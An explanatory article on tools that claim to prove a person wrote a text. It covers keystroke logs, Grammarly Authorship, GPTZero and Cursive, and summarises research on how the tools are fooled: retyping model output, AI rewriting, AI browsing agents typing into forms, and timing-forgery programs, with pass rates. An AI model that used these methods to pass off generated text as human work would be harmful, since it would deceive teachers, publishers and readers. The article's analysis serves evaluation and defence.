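# Proof that a person wrote a text: how verification tools work and how they can be fooled

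## What the tools claim to show and what they record

Writing-process verification uses a record of how a text was written to judge whether a person wrote it. A program in a word processor or web page creates this writing record by storing the writer's key presses, pauses, pastes and deletions, with the time of each, as the writer works. A tool may then issue a certificate, a report or signed statement about the text that the writer can show to a teacher, an editor or a reader. The main alternative is the text detector, a program that judges from the finished text alone whether a language model wrote it.

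Much of the research comes from education. Older plagiarism software searched web pages and other students' work for strings of words that matched a student's essay. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues explain in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* that this method misses essays written by language models, because a model composes new strings that match nothing in any database. They studied how the essay was typed instead. By 2026 book publishers faced the same problem, with much more money at stake.

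### A withdrawn novel

Jerry Falade, a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, sold his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, to Minotaur Books after an auction among fourteen publishers. The deal was reportedly worth more than $2 million (KERA, *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*, 2026). It collapsed in late July 2026 over suspicions that he had used AI to write parts of the book. Falade denies the charge. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) points out that his own agents withdrew the book. In the email to publishers, they said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion", but they did not call the novel machine-written.

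Falade and his agent, Marc Gerald, disagree about what led up to this. Gerald told the trade magazine The Bookseller that Falade gave conflicting answers about AI after an editor raised concerns, KERA reports. Falade told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI for research but not for the writing, and he maintains that nobody asked him about it. The reported case against the prose itself was weak. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) lists three complaints: sentences built on "this, not that", off-kilter metaphors, and a flat style. Illingworth notes that all three apply to much published human writing.

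The finished text is little help to an author in this position. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes an experiment in which 119 people each compared five pairs of short excerpts from detective fiction. One excerpt in each pair was by Agatha Christie or Dorothy L. Sayers, and the other was a model's rewrite. The readers chose correctly in 297 of 595 attempts, about what guessing would produce. Text detectors can do far better, but a detector's score is an estimate based on style, and a writer cannot rebut a bad score by pointing to the same sentences. Publishers also have a legal reason to ask for proof of authorship. The US Copyright Office holds that AI-generated material qualifies for copyright only where a person has contributed enough of the expression, and that writing prompts does not count.

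So accused writers offer evidence of how they worked. According to SmarterArticles, Falade said he had time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. Such files probably would not have settled the matter. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes another author, whose agent dropped her after a publisher ran her manuscript through a text detector. She provided 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but the suspicion remained. Friedman says this is because a writer can use AI throughout revision. Drafts show that the text changed over time, but not who thought of the changes.

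Illingworth is more hopeful about version history, the dated series of saved states that programs such as Google Docs keep automatically. He argues that nobody can manufacture three weeks of edits after an accusation has arrived. That is a good answer to the charge of backdating, but a writer who spent those three weeks copying from a model would also have three weeks of edits to show.

### Four different claims

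Friedman and Illingworth can both be right, because they have different claims in mind. A certificate labeled "written by a human" may combine at least four claims. Presence is the claim that a human body operated the keyboard. Origin is the claim that the person typing also composed the words. Binding is the claim that this writing record belongs to this text and that nobody has altered it. Identity is the claim about which person typed. Evidence for one of these claims can provide no support for another.

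A student who opens a model's essay on a phone and types it out by hand is retyping. The student pressed every key, so presence holds, but origin fails because the model composed the sentences. Max Spero, the chief executive of the detector company Pangram, raises this objection to tools that record typing, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese account of a WIRED report. Spero has an interest in making the objection because he sells a rival kind of product, but researchers who favour keystroke logs grant the point. Crossley and colleagues observe that students can transcribe an outside essay even into a closed writing platform with pasting switched off. Spero adds that a program could do the typing. If the software adds artificial gaps between keystrokes so that a person seems to be typing, this is timing forgery, and presence fails as well.

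Suppose a journalist writes an article from scratch in a recorded session. The journalist later replaces three paragraphs with versions written by a model and sends the new file to an editor with the old certificate. Origin still holds for the recorded session, but binding fails because the editor received a different text from the one recorded.

A record can belong to an essay (binding) without showing who typed it (identity). Suppose a student gives a friend the password to a writing platform, and the friend composes the essay there from scratch. The record is complete and matches the essay, and a person composed the words, but that person was not the student. Typing habits offer some help. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, cite earlier work in which 100 key presses were enough to pick out one person from a database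 of 1,000 users, and they argue that this would make it hard to hire a ghostwriter. But identifying the typist does not establish origin, because the account's owner may be retyping text they did not compose.

It therefore matters which claims a study tests and which it assumes. Mehta and colleagues present keystroke logs as "proof of authorship", but their detector is meant for a controlled platform where students cannot paste, upload files or use auto-completion. They also assume that students cannot inject keystrokes into the log or tamper with the logging, although they separately test the detector on artificial timings. Under those conditions, the detector mainly has to determine the text's origin. A novelist working alone on a laptop meets none of these conditions. Novelists also move between documents, redraft repeatedly and record voice notes on their phones, as 凤凰网 notes, so a single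 program may capture only part of an honest writer's work.

### Inside a keystroke log

The keystroke log is the most detailed kind of writing record. The logger that Crossley and colleagues built for their study of argumentative essays is a small program inside a web page that adds a line to the log each time the writer presses a key or uses the mouse. Each line records when the key went down and came up, the cursor's position in the text, the change to the text, and the type of change, such as input, deletion or paste. All other measures are calculated from these entries, including hold time (how long a key stays down) and the inter-key interval (the time between one key press and the next).

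Here is an invented log, with times in milliseconds (thousandths of a second). The cursor column gives the number of characters to the left of the cursor after each event.

| Line | Event | Down | Up | Hold time | Inter-key interval | Cursor | Text so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | 0 | 95 | 95 | – | 1 | r |
| 2 | a | 140 | 228 | 88 | 140 | 2 | ra |
| 3 | n | 265 | 359 | 94 | 125 | 3 | ran |
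| 4 | Backspace | 2,905 | 2,985 | 80 | 2,640 | 2 | ra |
| 5 | Backspace | 3,060 | 3,138 | 78 | 155 | 1 | r |
| 6 | Backspace | 3,210 | 3,291 | 81 | 150 | 0 | (empty) |
| 7 | f | 4,020 | 4,118 | 98 | 810 | 1 | f |
| 8 | l | 4,190 | 4,275 | 85 | 170 | 2 | fl |
| 9 | e | 4,315 | 4,407 | 92 | 125 | 3 | fle |
| 10 | d | 4,470 | 4,561 | 91 | 155 | 4 | fled |
| 11 | Mouse click | 7,930 | 8,020 | 90 | 3,460 | 0 | fled |
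| 12 | w | 8,610 | 8,702 | 92 | 680 | 1 | wfled |
| 13 | e | 8,745 | 8,830 | 85 | 135 | 2 | wefled |
| 14 | Space | 8,890 | 8,972 | 82 | 145 | 3 | we fled |

In lines 1 to 3 the writer types "ran" at an ordinary speed, holding each key for about a tenth of a second. After a pause of more than two and a half seconds, the writer deletes the word one letter at a time in lines 4 to 6. A shorter pause of 810 milliseconds follows, and the writer types "fled" in lines 7 to 10. After a second long pause, the writer clicks in front of the word at line 11, and the cursor position drops from 4 to 0. Lines 12 to 14 are an insertion, which is new text added anywhere before the end of the existing text. The writer typed ten characters and deleted three, leaving seven. The two long pauses took up about six of the nine seconds.

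A burst is a run of activity between two pauses, and the number of bursts depends on how long a gap must be to count as a pause. Researchers often set the limit at two seconds, which gives this log three bursts, in lines 1 to 3, 4 to 10 and 11 to 14. A limit of half a second gives five. Burst counts from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same limit.

A version of the document saved at the end of those nine seconds would contain only "we fled". The log also records the discarded verb and shows that the subject was added late, and this extra detail is the main attraction of logging keys. But the log doesn't show what the writer was doing during the pause before line 4. They may have been weighing one verb against another, reading a suggestion on a phone, or answering the door, and any of these would leave the same 2,640 milliseconds. Crossley and colleagues'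 logger records typing only in the input fields of its own web pages, which is sensible for privacy but means that it captures nothing from other windows or devices. Anyone using a log to judge where a text came from has to infer it from the pattern of the typing.

### Why composing should leave a trace

The inference depends on a theory of how people write. Hayes and Flower produced an influential model of the mental processes involved in writing, which Chenoweth and Hayes later revised. As Crossley and colleagues summarize it, the revised model describes four processes within a single writer. The proposer forms an idea to express. The translator puts the idea into words, choosing vocabulary and building the grammar. The transcriber turns the words into text through hand movements. The evaluator, or reviser, checks the language, including language not yet on the page, and changes whatever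 seems wrong. These processes run more or less at the same time and interrupt one another, so revising half a sentence may give a writer a new idea for the next one.

If the model is roughly right, people who are composing should pause where they have to decide something, such as at the start of a word or sentence, because finding an idea and a way to phrase it takes time. Revising should produce deletions, cursor movements and insertions. People who are retyping already have the ideas and words and mostly need the transcriber, so they should type more nearly straight through, pausing when they look back at the source. In an early comparison by Conijn and colleagues, which Crossley and colleagues summarise, 36 people wrote short emails of their own and also copied out a fable. The results fit this account, since people paused longer before words when writing the emails than when copying,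 and paused less within and after words.

The theory predicts that composing and copying will look different in the recorded session. This difference is related to who wrote the text, but it is not the same thing. Someone who drafts in a paper notebook and then types up the result is the author of every word but will still look like a copyist. Mehta and colleagues reuse an older collection of typing from 196 people, who first wrote freely and then retyped texts they had written themselves. The study uses the retyped texts as a stand-in for plagiarism. This is reasonable for studying what copying looks like, but a detector trained on such data learns to recognise copying, whoever the original author was.

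The theory is also weaker for a person who rewords a model's answer while typing. This writer borrows the ideas but still has to find words, and will probably revise them. That involves three of the four processes, so the log should look much more like a log of composing.

### Two kinds of error

Any check that accepts or rejects writing can make two kinds of error. The false-flag rate is the share of honest submissions that the check rejects. The pass rate is the share of copied or forged submissions that it accepts. The table below uses invented figures for 900 honest submissions and 100 copied ones.

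| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 honest submissions | 882 | 18 | False-flag rate: 18 of 900, or 2% |
| 100 copied submissions | 10 | 90 | Pass rate: 10 of 100, or 10% |

This check is right 972 times in 1,000, so a paper could report its accuracy as 97.2%. But of the 108 submissions that the check rejects, 18 are honest, or one in six. A check that accepted everything would catch no copied work, yet it would still be 90% accurate on the same submissions, with a pass rate of 100%. Accuracy depends on the mix of honest and copied work in a test, so papers need to report the two rates separately.

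Most checks compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the pass rate but produces more false flags. Some researchers report the equal error rate, which is the value of the two rates at the threshold where they are equal. This is convenient for comparing methods, but a university or publisher may have good reason to choose another threshold, since a wrong accusation and a missed copy do different kinds of harm. The pass rate also depends on the method of cheating. A check may stop nearly all crude timing forgery but let through most careful retyping, so a pass rate means little unless the reader knows which methods were tested.

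The same error term can have opposite meanings in different research papers. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" come from biometrics, the field that recognises people by their bodies or habits, where a false acceptance lets in an impostor. In a plagiarism study, the target may be the plagiarised text, so a false acceptance can mean that an innocent writer is accused. "False positive" is also ambiguous. Crossley and colleagues use it for honest writing that a detector labels as plagiarism, but in a system that verifies honest writers it would mean a cheat who got through. The terms false-flag rate and pass rate describe what happens to the submission, so they keep the same meaning however a study defines its target.

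## Records of typed, pasted and generated text

The simplest process tools record how each passage entered the document, for instance by typing, by pasting or through a built-in AI feature, and label it accordingly. They don't use most of the data in a keystroke log. Grammarly Authorship, made by the writing-software company Grammarly, works this way. Students have used it to produce more than 5 million reports, according to Grammarly (2026).

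### How Grammarly Authorship sorts a document

Grammarly Authorship became available in Google Docs in October 2024 and in Microsoft Word in April 2025. In both programs, it stays off until the writer turns it on. To do this in Google Docs, a student installs Grammarly's browser extension, clicks a thumbprint icon in the corner of the document, and gives the extension permission to read the clipboard, the computer's temporary store for copied text.

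Grammarly (2024) describes a method that relies on the clipboard to follow text from the browser window into the document. If a student copies a paragraph from ChatGPT's website and pastes it into an essay, the program can attribute the paragraph to ChatGPT. The first version's only algorithmic step was to decide which websites count as generative AI, and it did not analyse the wording of the text.

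The program then puts each passage into one of three main categories. "Typed by a Human" covers text that the writer typed, including text later corrected with Grammarly's spelling and grammar suggestions. "Copied from a Source" covers pasted text that the program can trace to a website or an AI tool. Everything else is "Unknown", including text that was already in the document when tracking began.

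Honest writers can easily end up with text marked "Unknown". Grammarly's help page, *About Authorship*, lists several ways this happens. In Google Docs, the extension cannot trace text from a private browsing window or from a program outside the browser, such as a notes application, though the Word version can name other desktop programs. Authorship also keeps its data on one device, so a student who starts an essay on a laptop and continues on a library computer will find the earlier part marked "Unknown". In Word, the tracked history may become unreliable after 20 pages, which is long enough for most coursework but not for a novel like Falade's.

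The finished report has three parts. The first gives the percentage of text in each category, the time spent and the number of writing sessions, each of which ends after ten idle minutes. The second shows the full text in colour, with green for typed passages, lilac for passages from traced sources and grey for those from unknown sources. Cards beside the text give the number of words added and changed. The third replays the typing and editing from start to finish.

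The writer sees the report first and decides whether to share it. They cannot edit it, but they can leave out the replay. In its guide for instructors, Grammarly (2025) recommends not penalising students who leave it out. The report shows the source of a copied passage only on paid plans.

### The Plagiarism Today test

In November 2025, a writer for Plagiarism Today tried Authorship on one honest article and several dishonest ones. The table gives the results from *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025).

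| Text entered in Google Docs | Result in the Authorship report |
|---|---|
| The tester's own article, written with tracking on | 95% human (92% typed, 3% corrected for spelling and grammar), 2% copied, 3% unknown |
| An essay that Gemini, Google's AI model, generated inside the document | 100% unknown |
| The same essay after rewriting with Grammarly's "Humanize" feature | 75% "Typed by a Human" |
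| An essay pasted from ChatGPT | AI-generated, with ChatGPT named as the source |
| An article pasted from a website | Copied from a website |

The report on the honest article was accurate. The 3% it labeled unknown was the opening sentence, which the tester had brought in from another editor. Authorship also detected both ordinary pastes. It failed on the Gemini essay because the text appeared in the document without anyone typing or pasting it.

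Authorship did much worse with "Humanize", a feature that rewrites AI-generated text to sound more human. Its headline figure wrongly counted the output as human typing. The report's details correctly listed 0% of the text as typed and 75% as "Rephrased with Grammarly's AI". They also put the writing time at no more than a minute or two, and the replay would have exposed the copying. But Plagiarism Today warns that instructors often trust the headline figure without looking further.

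This test, by one person on a handful of documents, was too small to establish an error rate. It does show that the categories were misleading, a problem also found in Grammarly's own materials. A sample report in Grammarly's instructor guide labels 81% of the text "Typed by a human". Only 13 of those percentage points are plain typing. Another 20 are typed text with Grammarly's corrections, and the remaining 48 are text that the student typed and then rephrased with AI.

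Less than a week after the article appeared, Superhuman, as Grammarly's parent company is now called, promised to display "humanized" text differently and to label Gemini's text correctly. It hoped to release both changes the following week. A month later, Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) confirmed the first change. Grammarly now labels text rewritten with its AI as "AI-Generated or Rephrased with AI", a category within "Copied from a Source". It still labeled Gemini's text "Unknown", which the later article called a much harder problem than moving a label.

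Grammarly announced the second change in August 2026, when it said that Authorship recognises text generated within a document, including by Gemini in Google Docs and by Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in Word. If this is true, the company has kept both promises, though the evidence for the second is its own announcement and not an outside test.

The new labels can also misdescribe a student's own writing as copied. As Plagiarism Today describes the rule, a paragraph that a student types and then has Grammarly rephrase will appear under "Copied from a Source". The rule would cut the "Typed by a human" figure in the instructor guide's sample report from 81% to 33%. The lower figure may be a better warning to an instructor, but the student did not copy the text that accounts for the 48-point difference. Plagiarism Today had suggested a separate category for automated rewriting, which seems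 more accurate.

Since March 2026, Authorship has been on by default in docs, Superhuman's own writing program. Reports there can also show which of the company's AI agents a student used and for what, such as research support, content generation or feedback (Superhuman, 2026). Instructors can now require a report for assignments in Canvas and Blackboard, which universities use to manage courses.

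### Replays, classroom tools and paste alarms

Authorship has to be running while the student writes. Google Docs stores a document's changes anyway, so its version history can often be replayed afterwards. The programmer James Somers worked out how to read that history and in 2014 released Draftback, which plays it back as a video. *Best Writing Replay Tool for Educators and Reviewers*, a comparison by Rashid published by the detector company GPTZero, describes Draftback and ranks GPTZero's own product first.

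That product, the Writing Report, also uses the Google Docs history. It marks large pastes as spikes on a timeline, and clicking a spike shows who pasted the text, how long it is and a preview. Authorship can also name the source website because it has access to the clipboard. When a document has several authors, GPTZero's replay separates each account's contributions. Besides labelling how text entered the document, it scores how natural the typing looks. Superhuman bought GPTZero in June 2026, as BetaKit's *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero* (2026) reported, so one company now owns both Authorship and the Writing Report.

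Teachers who favour these tools often want something to discuss with a student more than a verdict. Gortmaker (2026), in *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, contrasts the "black box" of a detector score with the conversations that are possible when the writing process is visible.

Cursive is an add-on for Moodle, another course-management system. It records keystrokes itself, in the text box where students write their assignments. *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* (Thibault and Sorokin, 2024) says that the tool stores each key press and release, the time, and code numbers for the student and the course. (Thibault founded Cursive.) The tool has no access to the clipboard, so it reconstructs the text from the keystrokes, compares this with the submitted version and highlights anything the keystrokes don't account for. That should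 catch text from an AI writing assistant as well as ordinary pastes.

Cursive also calculates an effort score:

effort = characters typed ÷ characters submitted

Suppose three students each submit 3,000 characters. The first composes the essay, typing 4,200 characters and deleting 1,200 of them, for an effort score of 140%. The second pastes 2,400 characters and types 600, for a score of 20%. The third retypes an essay generated by a language model and corrects a few typos, typing 3,060 characters for a score of 102%. A student who plans carefully and revises little could easily get the same score. The score separates the second student from the others, but it does not show whether the third composed anything.

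The most basic tools flag large amounts of text that appear at once. Google Workspace Marketplace's *Proof of Human* describes a free Google Docs add-on that flags jumps of more than 40 characters. The add-on also searches the document's earlier revisions for pastes made before it was running. It adds a table to the document with a "humanity score" and a certificate number. The number is a hash, a short code computed from data so that any change to the data gives a different code. A hash can help show that a file has not changed, but it does not show who wrote it.

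The table below sets these tools against the four claims.

| Tool | Presence | Origin | Binding | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly Authorship | Some support, from the record of typing | A paste from an AI site counts against it; typing does not establish it | Good, if the reader compares the report's text with the submitted file | The writer's account or device only |
| GPTZero Writing Report | Some support, from the replay and typing score | Weak support, from visible drafting and revision | Good for the Google document itself, but not for a copy edited elsewhere | Shows which account made each edit |
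| Cursive | Some support, from timed key presses | Weak support, from revision | Good, because students write and submit in the same system | A paid feature compares typing habits |
| Proof of Human | Weak support, from the absence of large jumps | None | Depends on what the certificate number covers | None |

Binding takes some care even where the table lists it as "good". In Blackboard, for example, students submit a link to the Authorship report alongside the assignment. The report contains the full text that Authorship recorded, but someone still has to check that it matches the assignment.

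### Words typed from another screen

If Authorship traces a paragraph to ChatGPT, that is good reason to think the student did not compose it. A record of typing is weaker evidence that the student did, because it shows only how the words entered the document, and the student may have retyped them from another source. Pasted text can also be the student's own work. Tech & Learning's *Grammarly Authorship* raises the concern that students who draft a passage in an email will look suspicious when they copy it into the document.

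In a question-and-answer document for universities from the 2024 test period, Grammarly admitted that Authorship would categorise AI-generated text as "typed by a human" if a student typed it in. The company said it planned to build models to distinguish genuine typing from copying, but it is unclear how far that plan has got. A sample chart in the 2025 instructor guide labels 4% of text "Unnatural typing pattern", but the guide does not explain the label and elsewhere states that Authorship uses no "inferencing model". The current help page still says that anything users type on the same device in a tracked document will count as "Typed by human".

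Grammarly has since added a text detector to its paid reports. Grammarly (2025) says it may help with passages that a student typed but that come from other sources or resemble AI output. This is a sensible second check, but a retyped essay then gets the kind of after-the-fact estimate that Authorship was supposed to replace. When Grammarly launched Authorship, it criticised detectors as inaccurate and warned that they could be biased against non-native English writers.

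Grammarly claims more in its sales material, where it tells institutions that its reports show "exactly where every word came from", which is false for a retyped essay. It also advertises a 96% drop in academic integrity violations at Rowan-Cabarrus Community College, from 27 to 1 in a semester. The college introduced Grammarly's AI detection along with Authorship, so the drop can't be attributed to Authorship alone. Some students may also have switched from pasting to retyping, so cheating may have fallen by less than recorded violations did.

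GPTZero's product page similarly mixes caution with salesmanship. GPTZero calls the Writing Report "evidence of process, not a verdict", but also tells writers that they can "prove" their authentic voice and that "typing patterns don't lie". The page does not directly address retyping. GPTZero's co-founder, Tian, describes a relevant staff exercise in *How Testing Our Own Writing Patterns Is Helping Us Preserve What's Human*. Employees wrote naturally, mixed their own writing with AI text, and tried to make pasted AI text look as if a person had typed it. Tian concludes that human hesitation and revision are "nearly impossible to fake convincingly". But the post gives no number of participants or error rates, and the exercises it lists do not include simply copying out a model's answer by hand.

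The developer of Proof of Human makes the strongest claim, "undeniable proof of original, human-generated work", on the least evidence. The marketplace listing does not mention retyping. A person retyping an essay adds one character at a time, so they would never set off an alarm for large jumps in length. Software that imitates typing might not either.

Cursive deals with the objection most openly, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* include "Can't students just retype from ChatGPT?" The company first replies that retyping takes nearly as much effort as doing the assignment honestly. This is hard to believe, because a student typing 40 words a minute can copy a 1,000-word essay in 25 minutes without doing any of the reading or thinking. Its second reply is better. Cursive says that copying tends to be more linear than composing, so "it is possible to detect" when a teacher watches the playback.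 It cites Crossley and colleagues' study as evidence of this difference but gives no false-flag rate or pass rate for its own product.

Teachers would also have to watch the playback, and Cursive markets its effort score partly as a way to avoid that. Its Moodle listing quotes a University of Maryland instructor who was glad not to have to "dive into the full revision history".

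## Typing rhythm as a test for software input

A program can enter a prepared essay one character at a time, so a paste alarm doesn't go off. The writing record then shows thousands of single key presses, just as it would if a student had typed the essay. But simple software presses keys at nearly even intervals, while people type familiar words quickly, slow down for awkward ones and stop to think. A rhythm check uses this difference to test whether a person was typing. It can't show whether that person composed the text, because a student who retypes a model's essay also types with a human rhythm.

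### The coefficient of variation

One simple measure of rhythm is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the inter-key intervals divided by their mean:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

Suppose a person presses six keys at intervals of 120, 95, 640, 110 and 135 milliseconds. The mean is 220. Subtracting the mean from each interval, squaring the results and averaging the squares gives 44,270. The square root of that, about 210, is the standard deviation. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, 0.96. Suppose a program then presses six keys at intervals of 50, 62, 44, 71 and 58 milliseconds. The mean is 57, the standard deviation is about 9.4, and the coefficient of variation is 0.16.

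Most of the person's score comes from the pause of 640 milliseconds. Without it, the other four intervals have a coefficient of variation of 0.13, lower than the program's. So the measure mainly detects hesitation, and it needs a sample of typing long enough to contain some.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes the measure fair to slow typists. Someone whose intervals were all twice as long would have twice the standard deviation but the same score of 0.96. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) instead treats the mean and the standard deviation as separate signals and gives a standard deviation of about 55 milliseconds for human typing. That figure suits fluent typing, but a slow or hesitant typist's could be far higher.

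The ratio doesn't measure speed. Intervals of 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1 milliseconds have a coefficient of variation of 1.0, close to the person's score, but the typing speed would be 500 keys a second, so a sensible check also looks at speed. The ratio doesn't measure order either. Sorting the person's five intervals from shortest to longest would make a very strange rhythm but leave the score at 0.96, so a forger could match the score with the right intervals in the wrong order.

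### Software that makes no effort to look human

Against crude software, the coefficient of variation works very well. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, compared 13,000 human typing sessions with 5,000 sessions of simulated software input. The human sessions had an average coefficient of variation of 0.987, and the simulated ones averaged 0.151. A threshold of 0.269 separated the two groups without a single error. (Condrey works for a company, Writerslogic, and mentions experience of building keystroke analysis systems.)

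The simulated software's average coefficient of variation, 0.151, is hard to explain. Condrey describes intervals chosen at random between 30 and 80 milliseconds, with every value equally likely. Such intervals have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 50 ÷ √12, or about 14.4, so their coefficient of variation should be about 0.26. Condrey does the same calculation, then attributes the lower result to "the distribution's lower tail after truncation". But a lower tail doesn't explain an average taken over all 5,000 sessions. If the software had behaved as described, many of its sessions would have crossed the 0.269 threshold.

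The main finding probably still holds. No human session scored below 0.44, so a threshold of 0.40 would separate people from either version of the software. Condrey reports 1,060 participants in the Stony Brook University collection, where Mehta and colleagues count 196, and labels all the sessions as free composition, although the collection includes retyping. These discrepancies matter little for a test of whether a person was present, since people did all the typing.

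A simulation may also not represent the software students can get very well. AI browsing agents are programs that use a language model to operate websites for a person, and a student could ask one to fill in an essay box. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and recorded seven agents and 56 undergraduates as they booked flights, shopped and replied to a forum thread. The agents entered text in several ways, few of which resemble typing.

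| Agent | How it entered text | Average inter-key interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, Atlas, Comet | Pasted it | – |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled the box directly, or typed when told to | Under 1 ms |
| Manus | Typed it | 1.4 ms |
| Browser Use | Typed it | 5.3 ms |
| Skyvern | Filled in most of a long text directly and typed the end | 9.5 ms |

In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to use keystrokes instead of pasting, but only Claude for Chrome changed its method. The students typed far more slowly than any of the agents, and the intervals between their keystrokes varied much more. They also often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

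Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier on typing, scrolling and mouse movements that distinguished the agents from the students, and from one another, with almost no errors. Commercial bot detection from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, caught only one of the seven agents.

Deletions were less useful than rhythm for detecting software. About 7% of Manus's keystrokes and 2% of Skyvern's were deletions, rates comparable to the students'. Skyvern repeatedly typed some text, deleted all of it and typed an equivalent version. A teacher who takes deletions as a sign of a person revising could easily misread such a record if they didn't also look at the speed.

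A basic rhythm check should catch an ordinary agent simply told to type an essay. Wang and colleagues warn that later agents may behave more like people. A student who wants to pass the check can also use software designed to imitate human timing, which is much harder to detect.

### Imitating one person's typing

Researchers studied forged typing long before language models could write essays, mainly as a problem in verifying identity. Some login systems check how a person types a password as well as the password itself, so an impostor has to reproduce one particular user's rhythm.

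Stefan, Shu and Yao (2012), in *Robustness of keystroke-dynamics based biometrics against synthetic forgeries*, asked 20 people to type short strings, such as web and email addresses, 35 times each. They wrote two programs to imitate a chosen user's typing. Neither program had any of that user's timings, so both used averages from the other 19 people and added random variation. The keystroke verification system accepted the forgeries about 1.5% of the time.

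The programs had two disadvantages. Many participants pressed a key before releasing the previous one, which the programs could not do, and Stefan and colleagues found these overlaps to be among the most revealing features. The researchers had also trained the classifier on examples from the same two programs, and they claimed robustness only against "the two specific types" of forgery they had studied.

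People can also learn to imitate another person's typing rhythm. In *I can be You*, Tey, Gupta and Gao (2013) trained 84 people to type an eight-character password with a victim's rhythm. After each attempt, a program showed them how their timing differed from the victim's. Before training, one of the best detectors of the time accepted 24% of their attempts at an easy password and 20% at a hard one. After training with only the victim's average timings, these figures rose to 63% and 42%. The 14 best imitators reached 99% when given full information about the victim.

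These results somewhat overstate the imitators' success, because Tey and colleagues scored each person on their best 20 consecutive attempts. A password is also short enough to rehearse until its rhythm is learned, which nobody could do with an essay. But the study undermines the idea that typing rhythm is beyond conscious control. Condrey lists the study's success rate as only 20–40%, which is too low and makes the newer forgeries look like a bigger advance than they are.

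### Forgeries that can imitate anyone

A program can pass as human more easily than it can pass as a particular user. As *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) points out, the attacker can use any rhythm that the detector classifies as human.

Condrey tested three kinds of timing forgery against this broader target:

- The first imitates the overall distribution of human intervals. It picks each interval at random from a stock of real ones, so it produces short and long gaps in realistic proportions but in no meaningful order.
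- The second imitates averages. It matches the mean and standard deviation of human typing and makes adjustments for particular pairs of letters. It draws on a symmetrical bell curve, though, while real intervals are lopsided, with many short gaps and a few very long ones.
- The third imitates sequence. A neural network trained on human sessions produces each interval in the light of the keys and intervals that came before.

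All 2,000 forged sessions passed at the 0.269 threshold, though the least variable scored only 0.274. Condrey also trained five standard classifiers to separate human typing from the crude simulated software. The classifiers used seven measures, including the mean interval, the share of long pauses and the typical length of a fast burst. They made no errors on the task they were trained for, but they accepted every distribution and sequence forgery and 99.8% of the averages forgeries.

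The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. Condrey's figures show what that would cost:

| Threshold | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sessions rejected | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 5.9% | 16.3% | 32.6% | 52.7% |
| Sequence forgeries accepted | 100% | 93.8% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 44.0% | 31.2% |
| Distribution forgeries accepted | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 51.7% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
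| Averages forgeries accepted | 100% | 82.8% | 44.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the check stops nearly all forgeries of the two simpler kinds, but it also rejects 16.3% of honest sessions and passes 59% of the sequence forgeries. Suppose a university applied this threshold to 900 honest submissions and 100 sequence forgeries. It would reject about 147 honest submissions and 41 forgeries, so nearly four in five of the rejected submissions would be honest.

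Even these numbers may overstate how well the check works. Condrey also measured the coefficient of variation in eleven public collections of typing, totaling 154,237 sessions, and found an average of 0.755. A threshold of 0.80 would therefore reject the average session. Some of the collections contain fixed passwords, which people type more evenly than essays. But the collections' averages range from 0.52 to 1.14, so a threshold that suits one task may be badly wrong for another.

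The distribution forgeries may also be weaker than they should be. Their coefficient of variation averages 0.703, but intervals drawn at random from a large stock of human typing should vary at least as much as those in a single human session, which would put the coefficient nearer 1.0. Condrey does not explain the gap, so the 3.5% pass rate at 0.80 may not show how well such forgeries would do in general.

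The table covers only one measure, and the forgeries also differ from human typing in other ways. The sequence forgeries came closest to human typing on the coefficient of variation, but they were noticeably slower and had many more long pauses. Each kind of forgery differed strongly from human typing on at least three of the seven measures. The order of the intervals also differed. In human typing, a long interval is slightly more likely to follow another long one. The two simpler forgeries lacked this pattern, and the sequence forgeries exaggerated it.

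A classifier might learn to use these differences if its training data included forgeries. Condrey accepts that this could work against the simpler forgeries but argues that an attacker could add the missing pattern. The paper tests neither claim. Condrey treats forgery as secondary because retyping by hand needs no technical skill.

### Retraining a detector on forgeries

Mehta and colleagues did test retraining. Their detectors look for assisted writing in general, so they use features of the text as well as the timing. They imagined a student who has a record of their own earlier typing and wants to give a model's answer a convincing typing rhythm. Their forging program calculates how long the student usually takes over each key and each pair of keys, then generates similar timings for the new text. It also adds some backspaces to suggest editing. A second version uses timings pooled from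 many people.

The forgeries defeated two of the three detectors, LightGBM and CatBoost, which both work from summary figures such as the average time for each pair of letters. The table shows the share of forgeries that each detector accepted.

| Detector | Forged from the student's own timings | Forged from pooled timings | Either kind, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 97.3% | 97.2% | 0% |
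| CatBoost | 93.3% | 96.8% | 0% |
| TypeNet | 0% | 0% | – |

Forgeries based on pooled typing data passed about as often as those based on a student's own typing, so recording it first would have gained the student little. Retraining the two detectors on forged examples cut the forgeries' pass rate to zero.

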